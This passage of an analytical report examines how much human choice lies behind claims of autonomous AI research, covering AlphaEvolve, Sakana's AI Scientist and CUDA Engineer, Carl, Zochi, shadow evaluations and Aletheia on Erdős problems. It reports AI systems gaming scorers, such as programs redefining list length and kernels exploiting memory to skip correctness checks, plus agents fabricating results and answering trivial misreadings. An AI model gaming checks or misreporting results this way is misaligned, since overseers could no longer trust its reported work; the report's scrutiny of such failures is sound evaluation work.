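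AlphaEvolve cannot edit its scorer's code, but the programs it submits can still cause the scorer to give a false score. One participant in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, describes a program that defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. A scorer that checked the length of such a list would get whatever value the program was written to return.

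Choosing the highest score makes the problem worse. Suppose a system produces 1,000 programs. The scorer measures 980 of them correctly, and these run at most three times faster than the original. The other twenty exploit a fault in the scorer and appear to run fifty times faster. The scorer is wrong about only 2% of the programs, but they are the top twenty, which people will want to announce.

People usually notice an exploit by looking at the construction. The mathematicians in the interview study relied heavily on pictures, because the programs could be more than a thousand lines long. Once they know what went wrong, they can make an approximate check stricter, add a second score that counts violations, or penalise the unwanted behaviour, and then rerun the search. Each repair is a human contribution that probably won't appear in the final construction.

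*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of optimisation attempts, uses a more systematic check. The researchers keep a separate set of real tasks for evaluating the agents' code. If a program improves on the score the agent could see but not on the separate tasks, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the scorer. The check works only if nobody uses the separate tasks to choose the winning program.

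### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Sometimes people find the fault only after the announcement. In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, presented the AI CUDA Engineer. It used evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run directly on Nvidia's graphics chips. According to Import AI (2025), the company claimed that the kernels ran common machine learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, the standard software library. The scorer had to confirm that each kernel gave the right answer and measure its running time.

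Outside users soon tested the kernels. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*. The article also quotes Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, who found a subtle error in the code. He pointed out that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given wildly different results, and thought this alone should have made the company stop and think.

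Within days Sakana issued a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Sakana credited an outside reader with discovering this. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) adds that third-party analysis had failed to verify the claimed speed-ups.

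The evolutionary search worked as intended, since it maximised the score. The mistakes were human. Somebody wrote a scorer with a loophole, and nobody examined the most surprising results closely enough before publishing them. Because Sakana had also released the kernels, outsiders found the error within days. If the company had published only the speed-up figures, readers would have had to trust the scorer.

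### What mathematicians did between runs

Bäuerle and Wagner's study gives the most detailed account of the work between runs. Eleven mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems of their own choosing, and created more than 2,300 experiments, about 210 each. The researchers interviewed them and analysed their messages and the system's logs.

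The mathematicians rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. They typically started a short one, looked at its output, stopped it, changed the setup and started again, and only later committed to a run of several days. They checked a new run several times on the first day and then about once a day or less. Some let a run continue after it had found a good answer, in the hope of finding a simpler one. They also had to be suspicious of good results, since one participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

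A conversation in the study shows how people changed a scorer. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few flat cuts as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found a standard solution but then kept trying new ideas with no sign of whether it was getting closer to a better one. The participant asked whether near misses could earn partial credit, but worried that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that incomplete solutions could guide the search while complete ones still scored higher.

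This was a substantial contribution to the search, and it came partly from the system's developers. A paper about the result could truthfully say that AlphaEvolve found the solution, and it might describe the final scorer in full without mentioning the versions that failed.

The 2,300 experiments don't provide a success rate. Many were slight variations on one another, and one participant found it difficult to tell their own experiments apart. The study reports that the work led to several papers, but not how many experiments each one took. The logs could show this, because they contain every configuration, starting program and scorer. Without such logs, even a conscientious mathematician might struggle to work out how many attempts were made.

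The study has limits as evidence about human contribution. The Google DeepMind researchers who ran it also designed the interface they were evaluating. Participants could ask the developers for help and faced no strict limits on computing costs. Interviews also cannot measure how much each intervention improved the result. The Nikodym experiment gives better evidence of that, because only the hint changed.

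### Have the successors automated the human part?

People have mostly chosen the problems and the scoring for the later systems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a form of encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it. A programmer still supplies the expert instructions, the first version of the code and the scorer. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the documentation for the commercial version, customers likewise supply working code and their own measures of success.

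*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. This is useful evidence that the method works outside Google. However, the problems came from AlphaEvolve's benchmark, so people had already found them suitable for this kind of search.

Scorer design has become partly automatic. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied, a mathematician describes a problem in ordinary language, and an AI assistant drafts the starting program and the scorer. A second AI agent looks for known loopholes. This helped people who rarely write code, and one participant said they would never have got anywhere if they had to write it themselves. But the first drafts were not always correct, so users still had to test and repair them.

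The assistant also depends on earlier human effort. AlphaEvolve's developers and in-house experts had spent months learning how to phrase problems for the system and which loopholes to expect, and the team wrote this knowledge into the assistant's instructions. For example, they had found that asking for a search with a time limit worked better than asking directly for an arrangement of spheres. A new user benefits from that experience without seeing it, and may therefore underestimate how much human guidance the system has received. The AI does not decide which problem is worth solving in any of these systems.

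### How much the choice of problems matters

The system deserves credit for the constructions it found, even though people chose the problems. Scientists generally choose questions that suit their instruments, and a better sphere packing is better no matter who asked for it. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up each problem, though that figure is slightly misleading because the team also reports getting better at prompting with practice. They could also study many problems without extensive expert supervision of each one, which is a real advance over writing a specialised search program every time.

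The choice of problems matters more for predicting what the system will do next. AlphaEvolve needs a problem whose answers a program can score, preferably one where a slightly better answer gets a slightly better score. The answer also has to be an object the system can produce. For example, it can show that a certain number of spheres fit around another sphere by producing the arrangement, but it can't show this way that no larger number fits, because that is a claim about every possible arrangement. Georgiev and colleagues say that in many of their problems, AlphaEvolve could address only one of these two kinds of claim.

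They also found that it excels at constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The 20% improvement rate in the original paper therefore applies to a favourable class of problems, and should not be extended to open problems in general, still less to research in fields that have no scorer.

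A fairer test would use problems chosen in advance by someone other than the system's developers. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) moves in this direction with a benchmark of unsolved problems, each with a program that checks proposed answers. Different systems can attempt the same set, and their failures count. But the benchmark can include only problems with an automatic check, so it cannot test a system on the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because nobody knows how to write a reliable scorer for them.

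## Counting the choices behind AI-written papers that passed peer review

Nobody has a reliable scorer for research papers, so several companies have sent papers by their AI scientist systems to human reviewers. The best-documented case is from early 2025, when reviewers at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, gave a passing score to a paper by Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist-v2. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) described the experiment in a technical report, and the team published another account in *Nature* in March 2026. In both, the team says that no human edited the paper and discloses enough about what people did for a reader to reconstruct most of the selection count.

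### What the first version needed from people

The first version of the system, from 2024, could not start from a topic alone. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes using it to study how to shrink the carbon footprint of recommender systems. The testers initially assumed that a prompt would be enough, but they had to supply a statement of the goal, a working program that loaded the data and trained the model, a second program to plot the results, and some seed ideas. The programs had to follow a special format, so existing code needed adapting. Each seed idea also needed scores for interestingness, feasibility and novelty, though the scores had no apparent effect on what the system did.

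The second version writes its own experimental code, which is a real gain in autonomy. It also chooses among experiments automatically during a run, so those choices belong to the system. Only the choices people made before and between runs need counting.

### From 161 ideas to three papers

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collected negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. According to the 2025 report by Yamada and colleagues, people gave the system this theme, and it generated around twenty ideas about core machine learning. They then changed its instructions to favour real-world fields such as finance, agriculture and public health, and it generated roughly twenty more. People picked two ideas from the first batch and one from the second. They ran each of the three several times with different random seeds and submitted the best manuscript for each.

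The report doesn't give the number of seeds, but a table of counts in the supplement to the *Nature* article provides most of the missing information. For each paper, people kept one item at each stage.

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiments | Write-ups | Result at the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Above the bar |
| Label noise calibration | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
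| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

Altogether the system produced 161 ideas, 30 experiments and 37 write-ups, from which people took three papers.

These figures don't entirely fit the earlier report. The second pool of ideas was almost seven times larger than the "roughly twenty" given there. The report also describes one manuscript per seed, so the eight experiments on compositional regularization should have produced eight manuscripts, but the table lists 24. Perhaps the team had the system write up the experiment it had chosen many times. A careful reader of the 2025 report would have inferred far fewer attempts than the number published a year later.

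The pest-detection paper also required more than selection. Because real-world data often needs manual preparation, the team chose several datasets from Kaggle, a data science competition website, and then looked for an idea that suited the crop-pest dataset. Choosing the data and changing the instructions were both ways of setting the problem. The paper that passed peer review came from the first pool, so it didn't depend on either.

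Experts made the selection. In the *Nature* article's statement of contributions, Yamada and colleagues name three team members who read many generated papers to select the submissions and checked the code behind them. All three had helped build or improve the system. One of them also tailored the paper-writing process to the workshop, and the writing instructions covered the workshop's format and its interest in negative results. The main text describes the adaptation as "simply prompting it with the broad theme of the workshop", which slightly understates this work.

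### How the team described its criteria

The published accounts give different reasons for choosing these three papers. According to the 2025 report, people chose ideas that fit the theme, were potentially interesting and differed from one another, and then chose manuscripts for "overall coherence and scientific quality". The *Nature* article lists three criteria: whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors, and whether the manuscript was formatted correctly. Sakana AI wrote in its original announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), that it had submitted what it thought were the top three papers, taking diversity and quality into account.

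The *Nature* criteria make the human contribution look more like quality control. Another group checking whether code runs or a figure is missing would usually reach the same answer, and software could do some of the checking. Assessing "potential interest" and "scientific quality" is much closer to the judgement an autonomous researcher would need. The supplement expands the three criteria into a longer checklist. Most checks are mechanical, such as looking for broken citations and duplicated figures, but reviewers on the team also had to decide whether an idea was realistic for current models and whether an experiment faithfully tested its hypothesis.

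A checklist alone would rarely reduce 24 write-ups to exactly one. Unless 23 failed, somebody had to compare the remaining drafts or stop at the first acceptable one. The same applies to narrowing 25 ideas to two. The 2025 wording therefore probably describes the final choices better, while the *Nature* wording better describes why people rejected most of the other drafts.

Sakana AI's announcement said that people "merely" supplied a broad topic and picked three papers, which sounds like a single choice among finished manuscripts. It didn't mention that people had already chosen the ideas, or that they had changed the instructions to get different ones. It also said that the team "encouraged" the system to repeat its experiments several times. This may only describe a standing instruction, since the software has a built-in step for repeating experiments, but if people asked for the repetitions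 after seeing results, they were steering the research.

### What the reviewers accepted

The workshop received 43 submissions, including the three from Sakana. Reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. The compositional regularization paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in about the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the acceptance threshold. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

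Because of the withdrawal, the organisers never held a meta-review, the final step at which they could have overruled the reviewers. Sakana AI acknowledged this in its announcement. The *Nature* article reports that the organisers would very likely have accepted the paper, so the difference between scoring above the threshold and passing peer review is small in this case.

The workshop's threshold was low: it accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. If every submission had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one of any three would be accepted 97% of the time. If the chance were 20% each, at least one of three would be accepted about half the time. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence that Sakana's hand-picked papers were as good as the average submission, though they may have been.

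The paper tested whether neural networks would get better at combining familiar parts in new ways if their training penalised large changes between successive internal representations. The experiments used arithmetic expressions and showed no clear benefit. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, because the program had drawn both sets from the same random generator without checking for duplicates.

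This is a serious flaw in a study of generalisation, because a network could answer more than half of the test questions from memory. The negative result may still be right, but the experiment was a poor way to establish it. The paper also misread one of its graphs and made a claim about another model that its results contradicted. The team listed checking the code among its selection criteria, so either the check missed the overlap or the team considered it tolerable for a workshop.

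The reviewers could hardly have found the overlap by reading the manuscript, and they had trouble with the text as well. The team noted that readers might wrongly think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, when it applied to its representations of the input. One of the two published reviews contains this mistake in its summary and recommends acceptance. The other reviewer gave a confidence rating that means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The experiment is good evidence that the system can write a paper that reviewers at such a workshop will approve, but much weaker evidence that it can produce a reliable finding.

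The team deserves credit for publishing these faults. Its researchers also judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

### Does filtering only save cost?

Yamada and colleagues defend the filtering as a way to avoid "a greater total cost", since the system would have produced the same papers without it. In their 2025 report, they compare the selection to a professor deciding which of many students' work is ready to submit. They say they wanted to find out whether the system could write at least one paper that survives peer review, and they leave the success rate for future work. They also say that even the final selection could have been avoided by sending every paper to reviewers, but they did not want to do that.

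This defence works for the claim that such a paper exists, especially as the team submitted to no other venue, so no unreported rejections preceded the acceptance. It is weaker for the pest-detection paper, because people changed the instructions and supplied the data that led to it. Without those steps, the system would have had different ideas to develop.

The "greater total cost" can be estimated. If all 25 ideas in the first pool had received the same treatment as the successful one, the system would have carried out 200 experiments and produced 600 write-ups. The computing would have been manageable, since the system typically takes between several hours and somewhat more than 15 hours to generate a paper. Reviewing the results would have been harder, because 600 manuscripts is about fourteen times the number the whole workshop received, and three reviews of each would make 1,800 reviews.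 The filtering mostly saved expert attention, which an autonomous researcher is also supposed to save.

Sending everything to peer review wouldn't sort the papers reliably either. In 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge some of the same submissions. One committee accepted 17% of the papers the other rejected, and rejected 52% of the papers the other accepted. Suppose that 60 of the 600 manuscripts were good, and that reviewers wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected papers at those rates. They would accept about 29 good papers and 92 bad ones, so roughly three-quarters of the accepted papers would be bad.

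The comparison with a professor is fair when it comes to authorship, since choosing a student's paper doesn't make the professor its author. But the lab still depends on the professor to know which work is ready.

One acceptance from three hand-picked submissions is very little evidence of the success rate. The other 34 write-ups were never submitted, so nobody knows how many would have passed.

The developers did grade some unselected papers with their own automated reviewer. In one test of the template-based system, 51 ideas about a single topic in neural network training led to 25 complete papers. The best scored 5, a "borderline accept" on the NeurIPS scale, and the average was 3.4. An announcement based only on the best paper would have described a system at the edge of acceptance at a top conference, leaving out the much lower average and the ideas that never became complete papers.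 If the automated reviewer's scores are informative, these results are closer to a success rate than those of the workshop experiment.

### Could the system's own reviewer have chosen?

The automated reviewer's main weakness is leniency. Among papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of those that ICLR had rejected, but rejected only 17% of those that ICLR had accepted. If 100 of 1,000 manuscripts were acceptable, it would approve 83 of them and 468 of the others. About 15% of the approved papers would be acceptable, up from 10% before the review. A human committee with the error rates from the NeurIPS experiment would raise the share to about 24%. The automated reviewer would also approve more than half of all the manuscripts. At that rate, about twenty of the 37 write-ups would have passed, and somebody would still have had to choose among them.

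The reviewer could probably have done better with different instructions. In one of the developers' tests, telling it to reject when uncertain cut wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised wrongful rejections from 15% to 41%. At those rates, the share of acceptable papers would rise from 10% of all papers to about 27% of those the reviewer accepts. The figures have margins of error of around ten points, but the trade-off makes sense for selecting papers, because a system that can always write another paper loses little by discarding a good one. The developers chose the version that best matched conference decisions overall, which was reasonable for predicting those decisions.

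The reviewer could rank papers as well as approve or reject them. Given one accepted and one rejected paper from 2025, it would score the accepted one higher about 65% of the time. That accuracy would help shorten a list, but it's not enough to find the best of 24 similar drafts.

All of these figures come from human-written conference papers, and they may overstate how well the reviewer judges machine-written ones. The accepted papers in the dataset were final versions and the rejected ones were original submissions, so the reviewer may have told them apart partly by their polish. A language model can write polished text about a bad experiment. The reviewer also reads only the manuscript, not the code, so it could not have checked whether the code correctly implements the idea, which was the team's second criterion, or detected the 57% overlap.

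This kind of failure seems to be common. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for research agents, warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. It cites Chen and colleagues, who found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of the tasks they gave coding agents.

One result offers some support for the automated reviewer. Under its normal conference standard, it rejected all three of Sakana's submissions. After people adjusted its instructions to a workshop standard, it approved only the paper that the human reviewers had also scored above the bar. Picking one of the three at random would match the human result a third of the time, and if people made the adjustment after learning the workshop's scores, the match is even weaker evidence. A better test would have had the automated reviewer rank all 37 write-ups before anybody read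 them, then compared its top choices with the team's.

### Carl and Zochi

Two other companies made similar announcements in 2025, and people did more of the work on their papers. ICLR's Tiny Papers track accepted papers by Carl, the Autoscience Institute's system. AI News (2025) reported that Carl wrote them with "minimal human involvement". Sakana AI quotes Autoscience as saying that people had to write the related-work section, polish the final language and edit the citations and formatting. Sakana was competing with Autoscience to be first, so it had a reason to stress these details, but it gives them in Autoscience's own words.

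Buntz (2025) reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* that ICLR workshops accepted three of Carl's four submissions. This rate is higher than Sakana's, but the two are not comparable, because people had rewritten parts of Carl's papers and the Tiny Papers track had lower requirements than a normal workshop. According to Sakana AI, Carl's reviewers recommended rejection on average, and the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers anyway.

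Autoscience has since built a business on its systems. In *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, Buntz (2026) reports that the company plans to deploy hundreds of automated researchers and offer companies the output of a full machine learning research division without the staff. Customers would need to know how often the research is sound and who checks it, and a few acceptances of partly human-written papers don't show either.

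A paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard and was accepted to the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. According to Scientific American, people verified the results before submission and handled communication with reviewers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list human involvement in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and writing the rebuttal to reviewers' criticisms. For Zochi's earlier work, which Intology presented as a human-AI collaboration, people also steered the experiments and made the figures.

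Verification can decide whether a paper is accepted, and so can rebuttal, since a good reply can change a reviewer's mind. Sakana's workshop had no rebuttal stage, and The AI Scientist could not have taken part in one. Zochi had a paper accepted at a main conference, and The AI Scientist produced an unedited manuscript, but neither achievement shows that a system can write a main-conference paper and get it through review without people.

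### Giving agents a question and grading the result

Reports of accepted papers can leave out any number of failed submissions, and reviewers usually have a few hours for each paper and may know little about its subject. To avoid these problems, Kirgis and colleagues devised a test they call shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then have the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

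They did this with two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage for each question, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web.

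The human involvement in this work is unusually well documented. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. During the runs, the evaluators fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked the agents to make their papers more readable. They had also improved the setup after a trial run on each question. They judged the trial papers too poor to send to the graders. These interventions all favoured the agents, so they can't explain a bad result.

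The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Africa and Nguyen both complained about dense writing and poorly chosen data. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

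The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with no human help except the bug fix and some logistics. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

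The agents ran into trouble when they tested those hypotheses. They used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped the hypotheses after weak results, and moved on to less ambitious claims. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their model budget. *Into the Unknown* points out that when a system chooses its own question, as in the AI Scientist experiment, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. This case helps to separate the two explanations, because people supplied good questions and the agents began with sensible ideas, so the failure came later, during testing.

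An AI reviewer had also warned the agents repeatedly. It saw only the finished manuscript, never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds of revision, and raised many of the same problems as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When an outside reviewing tool was more generous about the early drafts, both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Their own reviewer was somewhat generous too, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers the graders rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues caution that with only two papers, both bad, they can't tell whether the AI reviewer detected quality or would have rejected any paper.

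These agents could not abandon a failing project and start again. In the AI Scientist experiment, people partly made up for this by running an idea eight times and keeping one experiment, which allowed for fresh starts without the system having to detect that it needed them. Human selection may therefore have done more than check the final quality, even though nobody changed the paper's wording.

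Another run, on the tabular-data question, used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its developer's own agent software. It found a more realistic dataset but used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and again made no novel contribution. The weaknesses therefore don't seem specific to one model or piece of software.

With only two papers graded, zero acceptances is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to 66%, so the study constrains the success rate about as poorly as Sakana's does. The very low scores and the similar failures across five runs are more informative than the count. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team could not test Anthropic's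 strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited.

The two studies are compatible. NeurIPS has a much higher standard than the workshop, and Sakana's researchers had judged their own three papers unfit for a main conference. Sakana's team also chose from 37 write-ups, while Kirgis and colleagues graded the one paper that each main run produced. The best of 24 attempts at the persona question might have earned a better score, but experts would have to grade all 24 to find out, and carefully reviewing a single paper took days.

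## Counting attempts and failures on open mathematical problems

Experts can usually agree on whether a mathematical proof is valid, which should make AI results in mathematics easier to judge than machine learning papers. Most of the difficulty in judging them has been in establishing whether the problem was still unsolved, whether the proof answers what the mathematician meant to ask, and how many other problems the system failed to solve.

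Many of the claims concern problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left a huge number of them. Since 2023 Thomas Bloom, who later co-wrote the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, has collected these problems on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made partial progress on eleven others. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had instead found published solutions. Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as "open", explained that the label meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. OpenAI's researchers soon deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

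GPT-5 had still done something useful, because old results are hard to find in a scattered literature with inconsistent terminology. Terence Tao considered such searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. But "found a solution" can describe either a literature search or a new proof, and Weil's wording suggested a new proof.

The episode drew attention to Bloom's site, and more people tried AI on the problems. Tao then set up a community wiki to record AI-assisted progress on them. Such a record often needs correcting. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) list four problems for which people announced new AI-assisted results and later found earlier solutions in the literature. They also count ten problems on which language models had autonomously found something new by early February 2026. One member of their team helped produce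 four of those solutions with GPT-5.2 Pro and stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones.

Because people still report successes more readily than failures, Feng and colleagues gave one system every problem then marked as open on Bloom's site.

### A sweep of 700 problems

The system was Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. One part writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the system reaches a preset limit. Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose, so its checker is a language model and can make mistakes. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran it on 700 problems and recorded what happened at each stage.

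| What remained | Number | Who or what removed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked as open | 700 | |
| Answers that might be correct | 212 | Aletheia's own checker |
| Candidates for close study | 27 | Mathematicians, mostly from other specialities |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | Specialists, some from outside the team |
| Apparently new results | 4 | Literature searches by the team and outside readers |

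This is a nearly complete selection count, which few autonomy claims include. The team also graded the 212 answers, and these grades are easy to confuse with the stages in the table. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask, while the other 50 were valid answers to a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one. The first human screening must have removed at least 36 of these 50, because only 27 candidates passed it and 13 of those answered the intended question.

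Feng and colleagues report that 13 of the 200 graded answers, or 6.5%, were good. Those 13 answers cover 1.9% of all 700 problems, and the four apparently new results cover 0.6%. The 6.5% rate is useful to a mathematician deciding whether to read an answer that Aletheia has approved. Someone who wants to know how often Aletheia finds a new result when given an open problem from the site needs the 0.6% rate.

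The checker saved people from reading answers to 488 problems, but more than nine in ten of the answers it approved were useless. Nobody knows how many good answers it rejected, so the experiment only partly measures how well it selects answers.

Some of the misreadings were the team's responsibility, because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses. But the team also found that Aletheia tended to answer the easiest reading of an ambiguous question, even when a human expert would see that nobody could have meant it. This resembles the way programs exploited AlphaEvolve's scorers. In another case, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the site had accurately copied from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then realised that Erdős had misstated it.

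### From nine new results to four

Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new results. The number fell as they searched the literature, again after they showed the solutions privately to outside experts, and again after publication. They attribute every decrease to difficulties with the literature, and none to mathematical errors. Checking for earlier solutions and for the intended meaning of the problems took more effort than checking the proofs.

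Of Aletheia's 13 good answers, five pointed to solutions already in print. For another four problems, it produced a proof, but people later found an earlier one. Only the remaining four results count as new. Aletheia answered one part of each of two multi-part problems and fully solved two others.

The team read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the four rediscoveries and concluded that it had not copied the published solutions during the run. However, the logs cannot rule out that the underlying model learned the solutions in training, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

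The Aletheia team concludes that the problems its system resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. One had an answer in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to know that Erdős had asked the question. Another, from 1980, was almost identical to a question in a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team. The team's experts judged that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They also think it plausible that people had found these solutions years ago and considered them too minor to publish. The results therefore show that AI can resolve neglected questions, but give little reason to expect success on a problem that specialists have worked on for decades.

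The most interesting of the four is problem 1051, and the proof printed in the paper comes from a run made after the December sweep. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer accepted it, but the fifth thought one important step, which Aletheia justified by citing "standard comparison theorems", was not rigorous enough. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team printed the answer from the later run, which it had made for comparison on the problems already known to have good answers. The team disclosed this in a footnote and included both versions in its published logs.

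The substitution gives readers a cleaner proof but makes the original sweep look slightly better than it was. By the strictest grader's standard, the sweep produced three new results, and the only complete solution among them followed immediately from published work. People also rewrote all the printed solutions to correct minor errors and tighten the prose, though Feng and colleagues say the central logic is unchanged. Their title fairly describes the work as "semi-autonomous".

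### "Without any human intervention"

The same group (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) made the stronger claim in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that AI generated a paper on eigenweights (constants in certain formulas of arithmetic geometry) without any human intervention. They place the paper in the "essentially autonomous" column of a scale they propose.

The question came from research by Tony Feng, one of the leaders of the Aletheia project, and two other mathematicians. They had calculated some eigenweights but could not find a general formula.

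The group also had good reason to think the problem was within reach. Feng and his co-authors already knew the answer to an easier version, which somebody had submitted to an internal benchmark. At first no model could solve it, but the models made visible progress when given more computing power, and eventually one succeeded. The mathematicians liked its proof so much that they replaced their own with it. They asked Aletheia for the general formula only after this. Aletheia found one using methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians.

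Aletheia therefore deserves credit for the mathematics, since the group says Aletheia produced all of it. But a human author wrote the final text, as with all of the group's papers, because the group believes that only people can be accountable for a paper's contents. "Without human intervention" covers the steps between the prompts and the mathematical answer, but not the choice of problem, the trial on an easier version or the final writing.

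Feng and colleagues don't report how many attempts this success took, but they say that the eigenweights paper and two others grew out of a wider benchmarking effort, and that the models made no autonomous progress on most of its problems. They add that successes are rare and that finding them may currently take good intuition about what AI can do. That intuition is also a human contribution, and it would be hard to record. A simpler Gemini agent with similar computing power failed on all three prompts behind the eigenweights paper. This suggests that Aletheia's design mattered, but it doesn't show how often Aletheia would succeed.

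Outsiders chose the problems for another of the group's tests. In February 2026, academic mathematicians with no connection to AI companies released FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not yet published. Feng and colleagues ran two versions of Aletheia on all ten, without altering the problem statements. By majority vote of the experts they consulted, one version solved four problems and the other five. The headline result of six counts a problem as solved if either version solved it. Anyone using Aletheia this way would need experts to choose between the two answers.

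OpenAI claimed it had probably solved six of the FirstProof problems, but people soon found a flaw in one solution. According to Feng and colleagues, who work for a competitor, OpenAI admitted using human guidance but did not disclose what that guidance was.

### A harder list and a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra resolved two of 68 conjectures at the first attempt, addresses the problem of obscurity through its choice of problems. Bloom had previously criticised people for treating his whole site as a benchmark, because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For this set, he chose the problems he considered hardest and most interesting from 652 open ones. He included only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it.

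Adamczewski and Bloom limited each attempt to $300 and 72 hours and gave the models no human guidance. The models had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The models had to submit each solution as a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

GPT-6 Astra's most striking result was disproving problem 1, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, but the attempt exceeded the benchmark's fixed budget. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the test software charged it at the lower prices of an older model. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the cost of every attempt and found that this one had cost $405. They left it out of the benchmark score and reported it among the additional attempts, which brought the total to five. A company choosing its own criteria could easily have made the disproof its headline.

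The cost per success also depends heavily on which attempts people count. One of GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts cost $47. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and produced two results, or about $10,000 each. All attempts together cost over $220,000 and resolved five conjectures, or about $44,000 each.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of the same model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or about $200 per result. These figures exclude the failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems, and that the company did not disclose how many.

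### What a formal proof settles

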